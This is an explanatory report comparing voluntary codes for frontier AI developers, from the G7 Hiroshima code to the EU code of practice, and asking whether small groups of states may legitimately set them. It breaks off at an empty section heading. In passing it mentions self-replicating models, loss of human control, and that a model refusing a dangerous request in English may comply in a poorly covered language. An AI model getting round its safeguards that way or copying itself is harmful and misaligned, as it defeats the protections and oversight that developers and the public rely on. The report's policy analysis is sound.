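# Voluntary international codes for advanced AI developers, and whether small groups of states may legitimately set them

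## The forums, the codes and the dispute

Since 2023, groups of mostly wealthy states have issued voluntary codes of conduct for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These codes list actions that governments ask organisations to take but do not require by law. The best known is the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems (the Hiroshima code), which the Group of Seven (G7) issued in October 2023. Its eleven actions range from testing models before release to safeguarding personal data. It mainly addresses frontier developers, meaning organisations that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Since February 2025, these developers have been able to use a questionnaire run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to publish reports on how they apply the code.

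The code's stated aim is safe AI "worldwide". Seven national governments and the European Union agreed on its text, and the governments of most of the world's people had no vote on it. Some regard this as a sensible way to get rules written quickly, while others think a handful of rich states had no right to write them.

### Five forums

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its summits. It is an informal grouping with no permanent secretariat or legal status (Malay Mail, 2026), and France's Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs says it has no "official members". Each year one of the seven holds the presidency, sets the priorities and hosts the meetings, and the leaders end their summit with a joint declaration. Because the group has no legal status, it cannot make law. Its leaders can promise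 to act at home or ask others to act, and the Hiroshima code is a request to others.

The OECD does exist in law, as a treaty organisation in Paris with about forty member states, most of them high-income democracies, and a large staff of economists and policy analysts. Its members can adopt decisions that bind their governments, or non-binding recommendations. The OECD's AI Principles of 2019, on which the G7 built the Hiroshima code, are a recommendation. Even a decision would apply to a company only once a member state had written it into national law.

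Canada, France and other states set up the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020 to bring governments and experts together on practical projects. Its membership overlaps heavily with the OECD's but also includes India, Brazil and Senegal. The two bodies merged their work on AI in 2024. GPAI has no power to make rules.

The G20 consists of nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members include China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, so G20 governments represent well over half of the world's people. Like the G7, it has no charter, and its communiqués are political promises without legal force. The lack of a charter can also hurt members. The United States, which holds the 2026 presidency, has excluded South Africa from this year's meetings, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G7 France 2026, Évian-les-Bains Pre-Summit Discussion*.

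The United Nations is the main example of a universal forum, one open to every state. It has 193 member states, each with one vote in the General Assembly. Its Security Council can bind governments, and states often negotiate worldwide treaties through the UN. But General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations, and a UN treaty on AI would still depend on each state that ratified it to pass a law and enforce it against its own companies. The UN has no more direct power over a company in California or Hangzhou than the other four forums do. For the purposes of this report, it differs from them in its membership.

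### Texts without legal force

Lawyers use the term soft law for a text that has no legal force but can still shape conduct. The standard example is the 1988 agreement by the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from about a dozen rich countries, on how much capital an international bank should hold against its loans. The agreement wasn't binding, but more than a hundred countries eventually wrote the standard into their own rules, partly because investors and foreign regulators distrusted banks that fell short of it.

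G7 declarations can work in a similar way. They are not legally binding, but Germany's Federal Ministry of Health says in *The Group of Seven* that they have "considerable political impact", because the members' combined weight leads other countries and international organisations to look to their decisions. Legislators may copy a code for AI developers, large customers may ask suppliers whether they follow it, and a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

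The Hiroshima code, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications publishes among its *Documents of Achievement*, is presented in its own text as something of a stopgap. The text describes the code as "voluntary guidance", leaves each jurisdiction free to implement it in its own way, and asks organisations to follow it while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape*, by the human rights and digital policy organisation Global Partners Digital (2023), gives a reason to take such stopgaps seriously. It points out that enforcement lags well behind the passage of a law, and that in the meantime voluntary codes are the practical guidance companies have.

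The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, is less satisfied. On its web page *Hiroshima AI Process*, it welcomes the code and the company reports as progress, but it also reproduces its June 2025 appeal to G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law. CAIDP argues that voluntary commitments do not give people the legal clarity that protects their rights. The two positions are compatible, because a voluntary code may change what engineers do and still leave a person harmed by an AI system without grounds to sue.

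### From Hiroshima to the 2026 revision

The process began at the G7 summit in Hiroshima on 19–21 May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT. In paragraph 38 of their communiqué, which Japan's Cabinet Office reproduced in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), the leaders told their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" through a G7 working group, in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. Ministers were to hold discussions by the end of the year on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The leaders suggested topics such as intellectual property, transparency and foreign disinformation, but did not mention a code of conduct.

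On 7 September, the G7 digital ministers (2023) endorsed an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI. On 30 October, the G7 leaders (2023) welcomed two finished texts, a set of guiding principles and the code, and called on developers to commit to the code. In the same statement, they told ministers to consult governments, academics, companies and civil society beyond the G7, "including developing and emerging economies". The texts were already finished when the leaders gave this instruction, but they promised to keep both under review, so later comments could in principle still change them.

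The G7 digital ministers met by video for a little over two hours on 1 December 2023. *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023) lists the seven states and the EU as participants, and the OECD and GPAI as invited organisations. The ministers adopted the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which consists of the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code, and joint projects on matters such as countering disinformation. In their statement, the ministers (G7, 2023) called the outcome the "first successful international framework" of its kind and took it as proof that "democracies can act quickly". They planned to spend the next year seeking other governments' support for the texts and proposing ways to monitor whether companies applied the code. Digital Policy Alert records that the G7 leaders acknowledged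 the package in a statement on 6 December.

On 15 March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the ministers of the G7 (2024) undertook in a declaration from Verona and Trento to develop "tools and mechanisms for monitoring the application of the Code", with support from the OECD. The monitoring would apply only to organisations that commit to the code voluntarily. Brazil, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates attended as guests. In May Japan launched the Friends Group, whose member states have declared support for the process. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7's working group meanwhile oversaw the drafting of a questionnaire, with advice from experts across the G7 countries, and the OECD piloted it that summer with 20 organisations from 10 countries.

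The finished questionnaire, called the reporting framework, opened on 7 February 2025 (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the OECD receives the reports, publishes them and analyses them collectively. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a revised version in Paris, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers (OECD, 2026). The revision gives small firms a simpler form, covers newer technology such as AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, and sorts the questions by whether an organisation builds models, builds applications on top of them or only deploys them.

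The guiding principles read almost like a table of contents for the code, but the two differ in whom they address and how detailed they are. The October 2023 principles were for developers. In December the ministers extended them to "all AI actors", meaning anyone who designs, develops, deploys, provides or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth principle on digital literacy and sharing information about risks. The code still addressed only developers, and it is much more specific. For example, one principle calls for "robust security controls", and the matching passage of the code covers secure storage of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), a process for managing software vulnerabilities, and a programme to detect insider threats. A hospital that uses a chatbot to draft letters comes under the principles where they are relevant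 to it, but not under the code. The reporting framework has since made this distinction less clear, because the OECD now invites deployers to report as well.

### Clubs and kinds of legitimacy

Political scientists call a forum a club when its members choose who joins and write its rules alone. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, members agree among themselves which nuclear equipment they will export and on what conditions, and a single member can block an applicant. The G7 also fits, and Kirton (2026), who studies the group at the University of Toronto, calls it a "unique club". He reports a 2025 proposal by Victor Cha, John Hamre and John Ikenberry to admit Australia, South Korea and perhaps Spain. The three countries could lobby for admission, but only the present members could grant it. The OECD fits only partly, because its members choose whom to admit but states outside the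 organisation can adhere to its AI recommendation.

Whether a club may set rules for people outside it is a question of normative legitimacy, which is an institution's right to make rules, as distinct from its power to do so. South Africa's parliament under apartheid could pass laws and had the police to enforce them, but it had no right to rule a majority whom it denied the vote.

Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those an institution addresses or affects, that it has the right to rule. This belief can collapse even when the institution stays the same. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, many people in the region blamed the International Monetary Fund's loan conditions for deepening the slump, and several governments built up reserves so that they would never have to borrow from it again, although the Fund's treaty and voting rules had not changed. Surveys can measure perceived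 legitimacy, but they cannot settle whether an institution has the right to rule.

Legitimacy can also be classified by its source. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguished two sources in his work on the European Union, notably *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy depends on who has a say. A Swiss constitutional referendum has a great deal of it because voters decide directly. Output legitimacy depends on how well the results serve people. An independent central bank relies heavily on it, because nobody elects the governor and the public tolerates this as long as prices stay stable. Vivien Schmidt, an American scholar of European politics, later added a third kind, throughput legitimacy, which depends on how openly and fairly an institution makes its decisions. A US federal agency builds throughput legitimacy when it publishes a draft rule, takes comments from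 anyone and answers the main ones publicly.

A forum can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the General Assembly every state has a vote, but the result is usually a recommendation that governments can ignore. Even the Assembly's input legitimacy depends on whether one counts states or people, since Tuvalu's vote weighs as much as India's. By contrast, most of the countries that adopted the early Basel Committee's standard had no part in writing it, and the Committee's claim to legitimacy rested on the quality of the rules. The financial crisis of 2008 badly damaged that claim, and in 2009 the Committee admitted China, India and Brazil, among others.

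The G7's legitimacy on AI is also uneven. Its input legitimacy is low globally, because its seven members have about a tenth of the world's population. On throughput, Global Partners Digital reported criticism of the EU and the United States for giving people little time and a restrictive format for comments on the draft guiding principles. The G7 then published the final version three working days after the last deadline, which left little time to read the comments properly. On output, the members can point to speed, since they finished the code a little over five months after the summit. But the code's output legitimacy depends on what developers did with it.

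### The question in two parts

Global Partners Digital also found in 2023 that actors from the Global North, mainly Europe and the United States, led most of the key initiatives on AI governance. That October, the same month as the Hiroshima code, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative, promising "equal rights and opportunities for all nations". Defenders of small forums answer that their size makes them useful. France's Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs says the G7's select membership and shared values allow leaders to talk frankly.

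The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether the codes work, meaning whether developers that commit to them do more testing, security work and disclosure than they otherwise would. Evidence can largely answer that. The second is whether small groups of states had the right to set the codes. People who think rules earn their authority by their results will mostly judge this by whether the codes work, while those who think people are entitled to a say in the rules that affect them would consider it unsettled even if a code worked perfectly.

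## What the codes ask of developers

The official text of the Hiroshima code, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), is eight pages long. It has a preamble of about a page and a half, followed by eleven actions, each with a one-sentence heading and some detail below it. Action 1, on testing, is by far the longest, while Action 10, on technical standards, has a single paragraph.

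The wording varies in strength. The drafters usually wrote that organisations "should" do something. For softer requests, such as rewarding outsiders who find flaws, they wrote that organisations "are encouraged" to act. In a few places, mostly in actions 1 and 8, they wrote that organisations "commit" to something, which is odd because governments wrote the text and it has no signature page. Companies that want to show they follow the code publish answers to the OECD's questionnaire. Universities, charities and public bodies may also endorse the code.

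### Testing and monitoring: actions 1 and 2

Under action 1, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, mainly through testing. The tests should include red-teaming, in which the developer's staff and independent outsiders attack the system to make it fail or misbehave. Testing should happen in secure environments and at several points, particularly before release. Developers should also keep records of their datasets, processes and decisions so that investigators can later trace the source of a fault.

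The code lists seven risks for testers to consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in particular whether a system makes it easier for people outside any government to design, acquire or use them;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software;
- harm to health and safety, including what a system might do with tools, physical machinery or critical infrastructure;
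- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- bias, discrimination and violations of law, for example on privacy;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
- chain reactions, where one event goes on to harm a whole city, field of activity or community.

The list is broad for 2023. It includes self-replicating models, which then worried mostly specialists, alongside problems like biased hiring software. But it does not rank the risks. A developer could test thoroughly for bias, look briefly at weapons, and still claim to have followed action 1, because organisations promise "to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". The entry on cyber capabilities even allows that a developer might want to include them in a product, since attackers and the people who fix flaws use the same skills to find them.

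Action 2 asks developers to watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, deal with what they find, and keep a record of reported incidents. The G7 also encourages them to offer prizes or bounties to outsiders who report problems, a common practice in software security. Monitoring works best for a company that runs its model on its own servers, where it can see suspicious use and cut off an account. A developer that publishes its model weights for anyone to download cannot see how people use the copies or recall them. The code has no separate provisions for such developers, although several of the world's strongest models have downloadable weights.

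### Disclosure and incident sharing: actions 3 and 4

Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should give details of the safety evaluations, the results of red-teaming, the system's capabilities and limits, and its effects on matters such as privacy and fairness. It should be clear enough for a business that builds on the model to judge what the model is suitable for. For instance, a bank that wants to use a chatbot for loan enquiries should be able to learn from the report whether the developer tested the chatbot for discrimination.

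Action 4 covers the information developers share with one another and with governments, researchers and civil society. This includes evaluation reports, security risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get round a system's safeguards. Sharing early can be valuable because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on a rival's model too, but it can also embarrass the company that shares or cost it business. Developers have wide discretion. They share "as appropriate" and may protect their intellectual property, and the text contains no definition of an incident, no reporting address and no time limit.

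### Internal governance and security: actions 5 and 6

Under action 5, developers should write, apply and publish policies for managing risk, including privacy policies for personal data, user prompts and outputs. They should update the policies regularly and train staff in them. Developers decide almost all of the policies' content, so a company could satisfy much of action 5 with a policy that tolerates a great deal of risk, as long as it published the policy, trained people in it and kept it up to date.

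Action 6, on security, is more demanding. It asks developers to store model weights securely and limit who has access to them, manage vulnerabilities, look for insider threats, protect their algorithms, servers and datasets, and assess cybersecurity risks. The insider-threat programme should match the protection the company already gives its most valuable trade secrets. This is one of the few usable standards in the code, since an auditor could compare how a company guards its weights with how it guards, say, its unreleased financial results.

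Action 6 addresses "unsanctioned release" and "unauthorized access", so it does not prevent a company from giving its weights away with management's approval.

### The remaining actions: 7 to 11

Under action 7, developers should give people ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks, which are signals hidden in a picture, recording or text that software can detect. They should also try to build tools that let users check whether a particular item came from the developer's system. Under action 8, they should prioritize research on safety, security and social risks, and investment in measures that reduce them. The topics include protecting children, avoiding misinformation and limiting environmental harm.

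Action 9 is about doing good rather than preventing harm. Developers should give priority to systems that help with "the world's greatest challenges", such as the climate crisis, health and education, in support of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They should also support digital literacy. This action is so broad that any large AI company could probably find something to report under it. Action 10 encourages developers to help write international technical standards and, where appropriate, to use them.

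Action 11 of the G7 code encourages developers to manage the quality of training data to reduce harmful bias, keep systems from revealing confidential information, and adopt "appropriate safeguards" to respect privacy and copyright. It also tells them to comply with the laws that already apply to them. At the time, authors and artists were suing developers in US courts for training on their work, and the G7 members had different copyright laws. The members could all accept the phrase "appropriate safeguards", which leaves the courts to decide whether developers must ask permission.

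### What would count as a breach?

"As appropriate", "where appropriate" and close variants appear about sixteen times in the eleven actions. Action 7 also contains the qualifier "where technically feasible".

Suppose a company releases an image generator that doesn't watermark its pictures. It could argue that watermarking isn't technically feasible, because users can destroy a watermark by cropping or compressing the picture. If engineers reply that newer watermarks survive this, the company could say that a watermark isn't appropriate for its product, perhaps because its customers are designers who edit the pictures heavily before publishing them. It could also offer a web page that estimates whether a picture came from its model, since the action allows "other techniques". Each of these answers might be honest, and an outsider would struggle to show that one wasn't.

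For a breach to be clear, management would have to do something like switch off a working watermark that the company's own engineers consider cheap and reliable, because customers complain, and provide no substitute. Even then, outsiders would need the company's internal documents to find out, and the G7 has named nobody to decide whether the complaints made the watermark inappropriate.

One sentence in action 7 is much firmer. It says that provenance data, meaning information attached to a file about where it came from, should identify the service or model that made the content, but not the user. If a company attaches provenance data without that identifier, anyone who opens the published file can see that the company has departed from the code. By contrast, only the company can know whether it has met a requirement to do what is appropriate.

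The qualifiers can fairly be defended, because the same eleven actions apply to a small university laboratory and to a company worth a trillion dollars, and they cover systems that write text, clone voices or design proteins. A watermark makes little sense for a protein. Watermarks for text were also unreliable in 2023, and a fixed duty to use them might have locked in a poor technique. Some flexibility was probably unavoidable in a text this general. But the drafters could have asked companies to publish a reason whenever they decided a step was not appropriate, which would have kept the flexibility and let outsiders test the reason.

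### What the Hiroshima code leaves out

The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems", which it defines only as including "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many different tasks.) It gives no threshold for computing power or number of users, and no list of capabilities. A developer whose model is a year behind the leading ones cannot tell from the text whether the code applies to it. It is also unclear whether the code still covers a model that was among the most advanced in 2023, now that far stronger ones exist.

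The code also lacks thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a developer has to do something different, such as tighten security or delay a release. Under action 1, a developer tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the code does not define a failing result. Action 3 comes close to setting a threshold when it refers to red-teaming that evaluates a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". This implies that some models are unfit, but the code gives no criteria for identifying them.

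The codes set no deadline for any action. Developers should keep documents "up-to-date" and review security measures "regularly". A company could report a serious incident eighteen months after it happened without missing a deadline, though it would have trouble defending the delay.

Finally, the code contains no explicit duty to stop. The closest provision is a sentence in the preamble saying that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Taken literally, this is a strong prohibition, arguably stronger than anything in the eleven actions. But the code does not connect it to the testing in action 1, which aims to ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". Someone who expects large benefits can consider a substantial risk reasonable. A company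 whose tests turn out badly therefore has two different standards to choose from and no procedure for applying either.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments filled some of these gaps seven months after the Hiroshima code. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, at the second in a series of international AI summits. The policy database AGORA has an unofficial copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Unlike the Hiroshima code, the commitments have signatories. The first sixteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Nine are from the United States, two from South Korea, two from the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, France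 and China.

The UK government added organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, a few days before the next summit, in Paris. According to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, they were the chip maker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. That brought the total to twenty.

Much of the Seoul text resembles the Hiroshima code. One paragraph commits the companies to red-teaming, information sharing, protection of model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-made audio and pictures, public reports on capabilities, research on social risks, and work on the world's greatest challenges. Each of these has a counterpart among the Hiroshima actions, and the wording of many goes back to voluntary commitments that seven American companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. The Seoul text has no equivalent of the Hiroshima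 provisions on personal data and copyright.

The new commitment at Seoul, made by sixteen companies, was to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's written plan for testing its models for severe dangers and acting on the results. The idea came from the companies, several of which had begun to publish such plans voluntarily in September 2023, as the testing organisation METR recounts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

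The framework must include thresholds at which a model's severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduces them. The company sets the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", which may include its home government. It can define them by the model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. It must explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

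In paragraph IV, the companies promise that, in an extreme case, they will neither release a model nor go on developing it if no safeguard can bring its risks under the thresholds they have set.

In a simplified example, a company decides that it would be intolerable for its model to give a chemistry graduate substantial help in making a nerve agent. It tests a new model and finds that it gives such help. The company then trains the model to refuse these requests, adds a filter that blocks them, and limits access to customers whose identity it has checked. It tests the model again and may release it if the remaining risk is below the threshold. If testers still get round the safeguards and the company has nothing else to try, it has promised not to release the model or continue developing it. The promise to stop development matters because a thief can steal a model that the company never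 released, and the company's own staff may use it.

The company controls nearly every step of this process. It writes the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Paragraph IV refers to development and deployment continuing only if the companies themselves "assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". They may also change their approach later, provided they publish the change and their reasons. A company about to cross a threshold could therefore raise it and explain why. The UK government told the press that companies had committed not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", a summary that omits the fact that each company decides what is sufficient.

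The Seoul promise gives outsiders more to check than anything in the Hiroshima code. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, and failing to publish one is a clear breach. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty companies had published one as of December 2025. Readers can compare the thresholds in a company's framework with those of other companies and with the company's own test results. They can also see when a company weakens a threshold, because it has to make the change publicly.

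The provisions on openness are less demanding. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share more detail with trusted actors, such as their home government. They also commit to explaining "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

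### The Chinese industry commitments

In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) published safety commitments with seventeen signatories. AGORA's English copy, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and others. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name, and MiniMax and 01.AI appear under their registered names. After February 2025, three Chinese companies (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) were on both this list and the Seoul one.

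The signatories of the Chinese text make six commitments. They will set up safety teams with a named leader, test models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, tell the public what their models can and cannot do, and research new risks. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compares the text with the Seoul commitments. He finds similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation, with identical language in places, and concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. This is consistent with the timing and with the fact that the people behind the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before that summit.

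The Chinese commitments least resemble the Seoul text on the point that was new at Seoul. The signatories promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but they set no level of risk that they would refuse to accept and do not promise to hold back a model. The testing provisions cover reliability in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, but not weapons. The Chinese text has more on data and infrastructure than the Seoul text, and it covers safety measures for open-source releases. Part of the difference may be linguistic, since the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Singer suggests an economic reason. The Chinese government wanted AI to drive growth and, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, did not want to appear to be overregulating again.

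He also argues that the commitments matter more in China than a similar industry pledge would in the West. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which announced them, is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the alliance. An earlier pledge from the alliance's work in 2019 and 2020 contributed to China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that pattern holds, Chinese companies have a reason to take voluntary commitments seriously, because they may become binding. This is only one precedent, though, and a company could equally decide to wait for the regulation.

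A revised version appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions with government backing. The information-security site Secrss (2025) reprinted CAICT's announcement with the full text. The sixth commitment now includes assessing and preventing the misuse of AI "in high-risk scenarios", and a new seventh covers international cooperation and public education. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, notes that the revision dropped the earlier references to AI agents and robots and did not define the new frontier risks. CAICT planned to work with the signatories on disclosure and on "testing and verification" (a literal translation). This would go further than self-reporting if the tests took place and the results were published.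 According to Concordia AI, the 43 practices that the companies had disclosed by then were fairly generic.

The current list of signatories is disputed. Concordia AI found five new names on the official website (Honor, Qi An-Xin, Sangfor, Vivo and ZTE), which would bring the total from the original seventeen to twenty-two. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. A reader commenting on the article called this misleading, saying that the second text was a work plan companies had not yet been asked to sign and that DeepSeek had disclosed how it applied the first. DeepSeek appears to have signed the six commitments of 2024, but its position on the 2025 additions is unclear.

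### New Delhi and Washington

India hosted the fourth AI summit in February 2026, where its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune (2026) described them as a pair of voluntary safety commitments. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, the participants were leading frontier companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket. They committed to improving understanding of how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and other matters, and to evaluating models in more languages and local contexts.

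Of the two New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, the one on evaluation is more clearly about safety than the one on usage, which is about economic statistics. Developers do most of their safety testing in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a language that its training barely covered. This is a practical problem for a country with hundreds of languages, and neither the Hiroshima nor the Seoul text deals with it. The Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026) emphasizes inclusion and privacy. The minister presented the commitments as part of a perspective on AI governance led by the Global South. Neither commitment covers what a company should do when a test shows that its model is dangerous.

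President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a national text of 29 September 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, 2026), but nobody can enforce it in court.

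Under the Hiroshima code, independent outsiders should take part in testing. This is a narrower job than external auditing, because a tester examines a model while an auditor can examine the company. Financial auditors work to accounting standards that somebody else has written. If an AI company writes its own internal controls, however, its auditor can check whether the company follows them but may have no basis for calling them too weak. Much will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether the public sees their reports.

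### The EU code and the law behind it

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but unlike the other texts it is tied to legal duties. Independent experts drafted it at the invitation of the European Commission, with comments from companies, academics and civil society. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, and the code is one way for a company to show that it meets them. Meta, which refused to sign, has the same duties as signatories such as Google, but has to convince the Commission by other means that it meets them.

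Under the Act, all providers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This threshold is a crude stand-in for capability, and the Commission can change it, but developers can work out in advance whether their models exceed it. They cannot be as certain about whether the Hiroshima code applies to them.

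The code's chapter on safety and security applies to these larger models. It has much in common with the Seoul commitments, including a safety framework and levels of risk that the company defines itself, but it goes further. The signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must send its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, along with a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. It may go ahead with a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. It must also submit an initial incident report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights.

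Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, so there has been almost no time to see how the Commission uses it. The fine is for breaking the Act, not the code, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. More than twenty companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

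### The six texts compared

| Text | Author | Signatories | Thresholds | Checking | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (October 2023) | G7 governments | No list; organisations publish reports through the OECD | None | Self-reporting | None |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | UK and South Korean governments, with companies | 20 companies, up from 16 | Each company sets its own for severe risks | Public safety framework; more detail to home governments "as appropriate" | None |
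| Chinese industry commitments (December 2024, revised July 2025) | AIIA and CAICT | 17 companies at first; 22 on the official website in July 2025 | "Risk baselines" that each company sets; no level at which it must stop | Self-disclosure; CAICT plans testing | None in the text |
| New Delhi commitments (February 2026) | Indian government, with companies | Frontier companies and Indian developers, including Sarvam and Soket | None announced | None announced | None |
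| White House accord (September 2026) | US administration, with companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None reported | External auditor, board committee and a government overseer | None in law |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Independent experts, at the European Commission's invitation | More than 20 companies; xAI in part | Each company sets its own risk levels, which the AI Office can question | Framework and model reports go to the AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |

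No government or international body set the level of danger at which a company must stop in any of the six codes. The companies write any thresholds that exist. One reason is that in 2024 nobody knew how to measure these risks well, and the companies had most of the relevant expertise and all of the access to the models. Only the EU's arrangement lets an outside authority with legal powers tell a company that its threshold is too lax, and the Commission will need its own experts to argue this convincingly.

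The lists also overlap, so it is hard to tell what any one text achieves. Google, for example, has signed the Seoul commitments, the White House accord and the EU code. If it tests a new model for help with biological weapons and publishes the results, it has done something that actions 1 and 3 of the Hiroshima code also call for. But it would have had to run much the same test for the EU or risk a fine, and it might have done so anyway to protect its reputation. The effect of a purely voluntary code should be easier to see in companies that face no comparable legal duty, or in years before the duty applied.

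## Reporting, checking and compliance

The G7 wanted to know whether companies apply the Hiroshima code, so the OECD asks companies to report on this themselves. The first version of the reporting framework had 39 questions in seven parts. A January 2026 Brookings Institution study by Bogen and colleagues lists the parts as risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency reports, governance and incidents, labels for AI-made content, safety research, and benefits to society. Companies answered in their own words and at any length, and could write about a single model or the whole firm.

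### From questionnaire to public page

Under the OECD's procedure, set out in *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a company attests that its report is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's secretariat then checks that the company is from an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links open, but "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". It publishes the report in full under the company's name. A company that has also committed to the code gets its name and logo on a page called the HAIP (Hiroshima AI Process) Brand. The OECD warns that a place on this page is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

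Companies must leave confidential material out of their reports, according to the notice above the OECD's list. This is sensible because the OECD publishes everything, but it also excludes much of the evidence that could prove a claim. For example, a company can write that it guards its model weights well, but the audit that would show this is probably confidential. The OECD may ask for non-public documents to support a report, but its secretariat does not assess substance, so it is hard to see what it would do with them.

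Each company should complete the questionnaire at least once every twelve months. The OECD may remove a company from the brand page if it misses that deadline, turns out to come from an ineligible country, ignores a request for a further submission, acts inconsistently with its own report, or knowingly gives false information.

Only this last ground concerns safety, and the secretariat does not look for such discrepancies, so an employee, a journalist or a rival would have to find them. Suppose a company reports that outside experts test each of its models before release, and a former employee shows that no outsider tested the latest one. The OECD could then remove the company's logo. If the company had written that it works with outside experts "where appropriate", the employee's evidence would not contradict its report, so the rule gives companies a reason to write vaguely.

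### What version 2.0 changed

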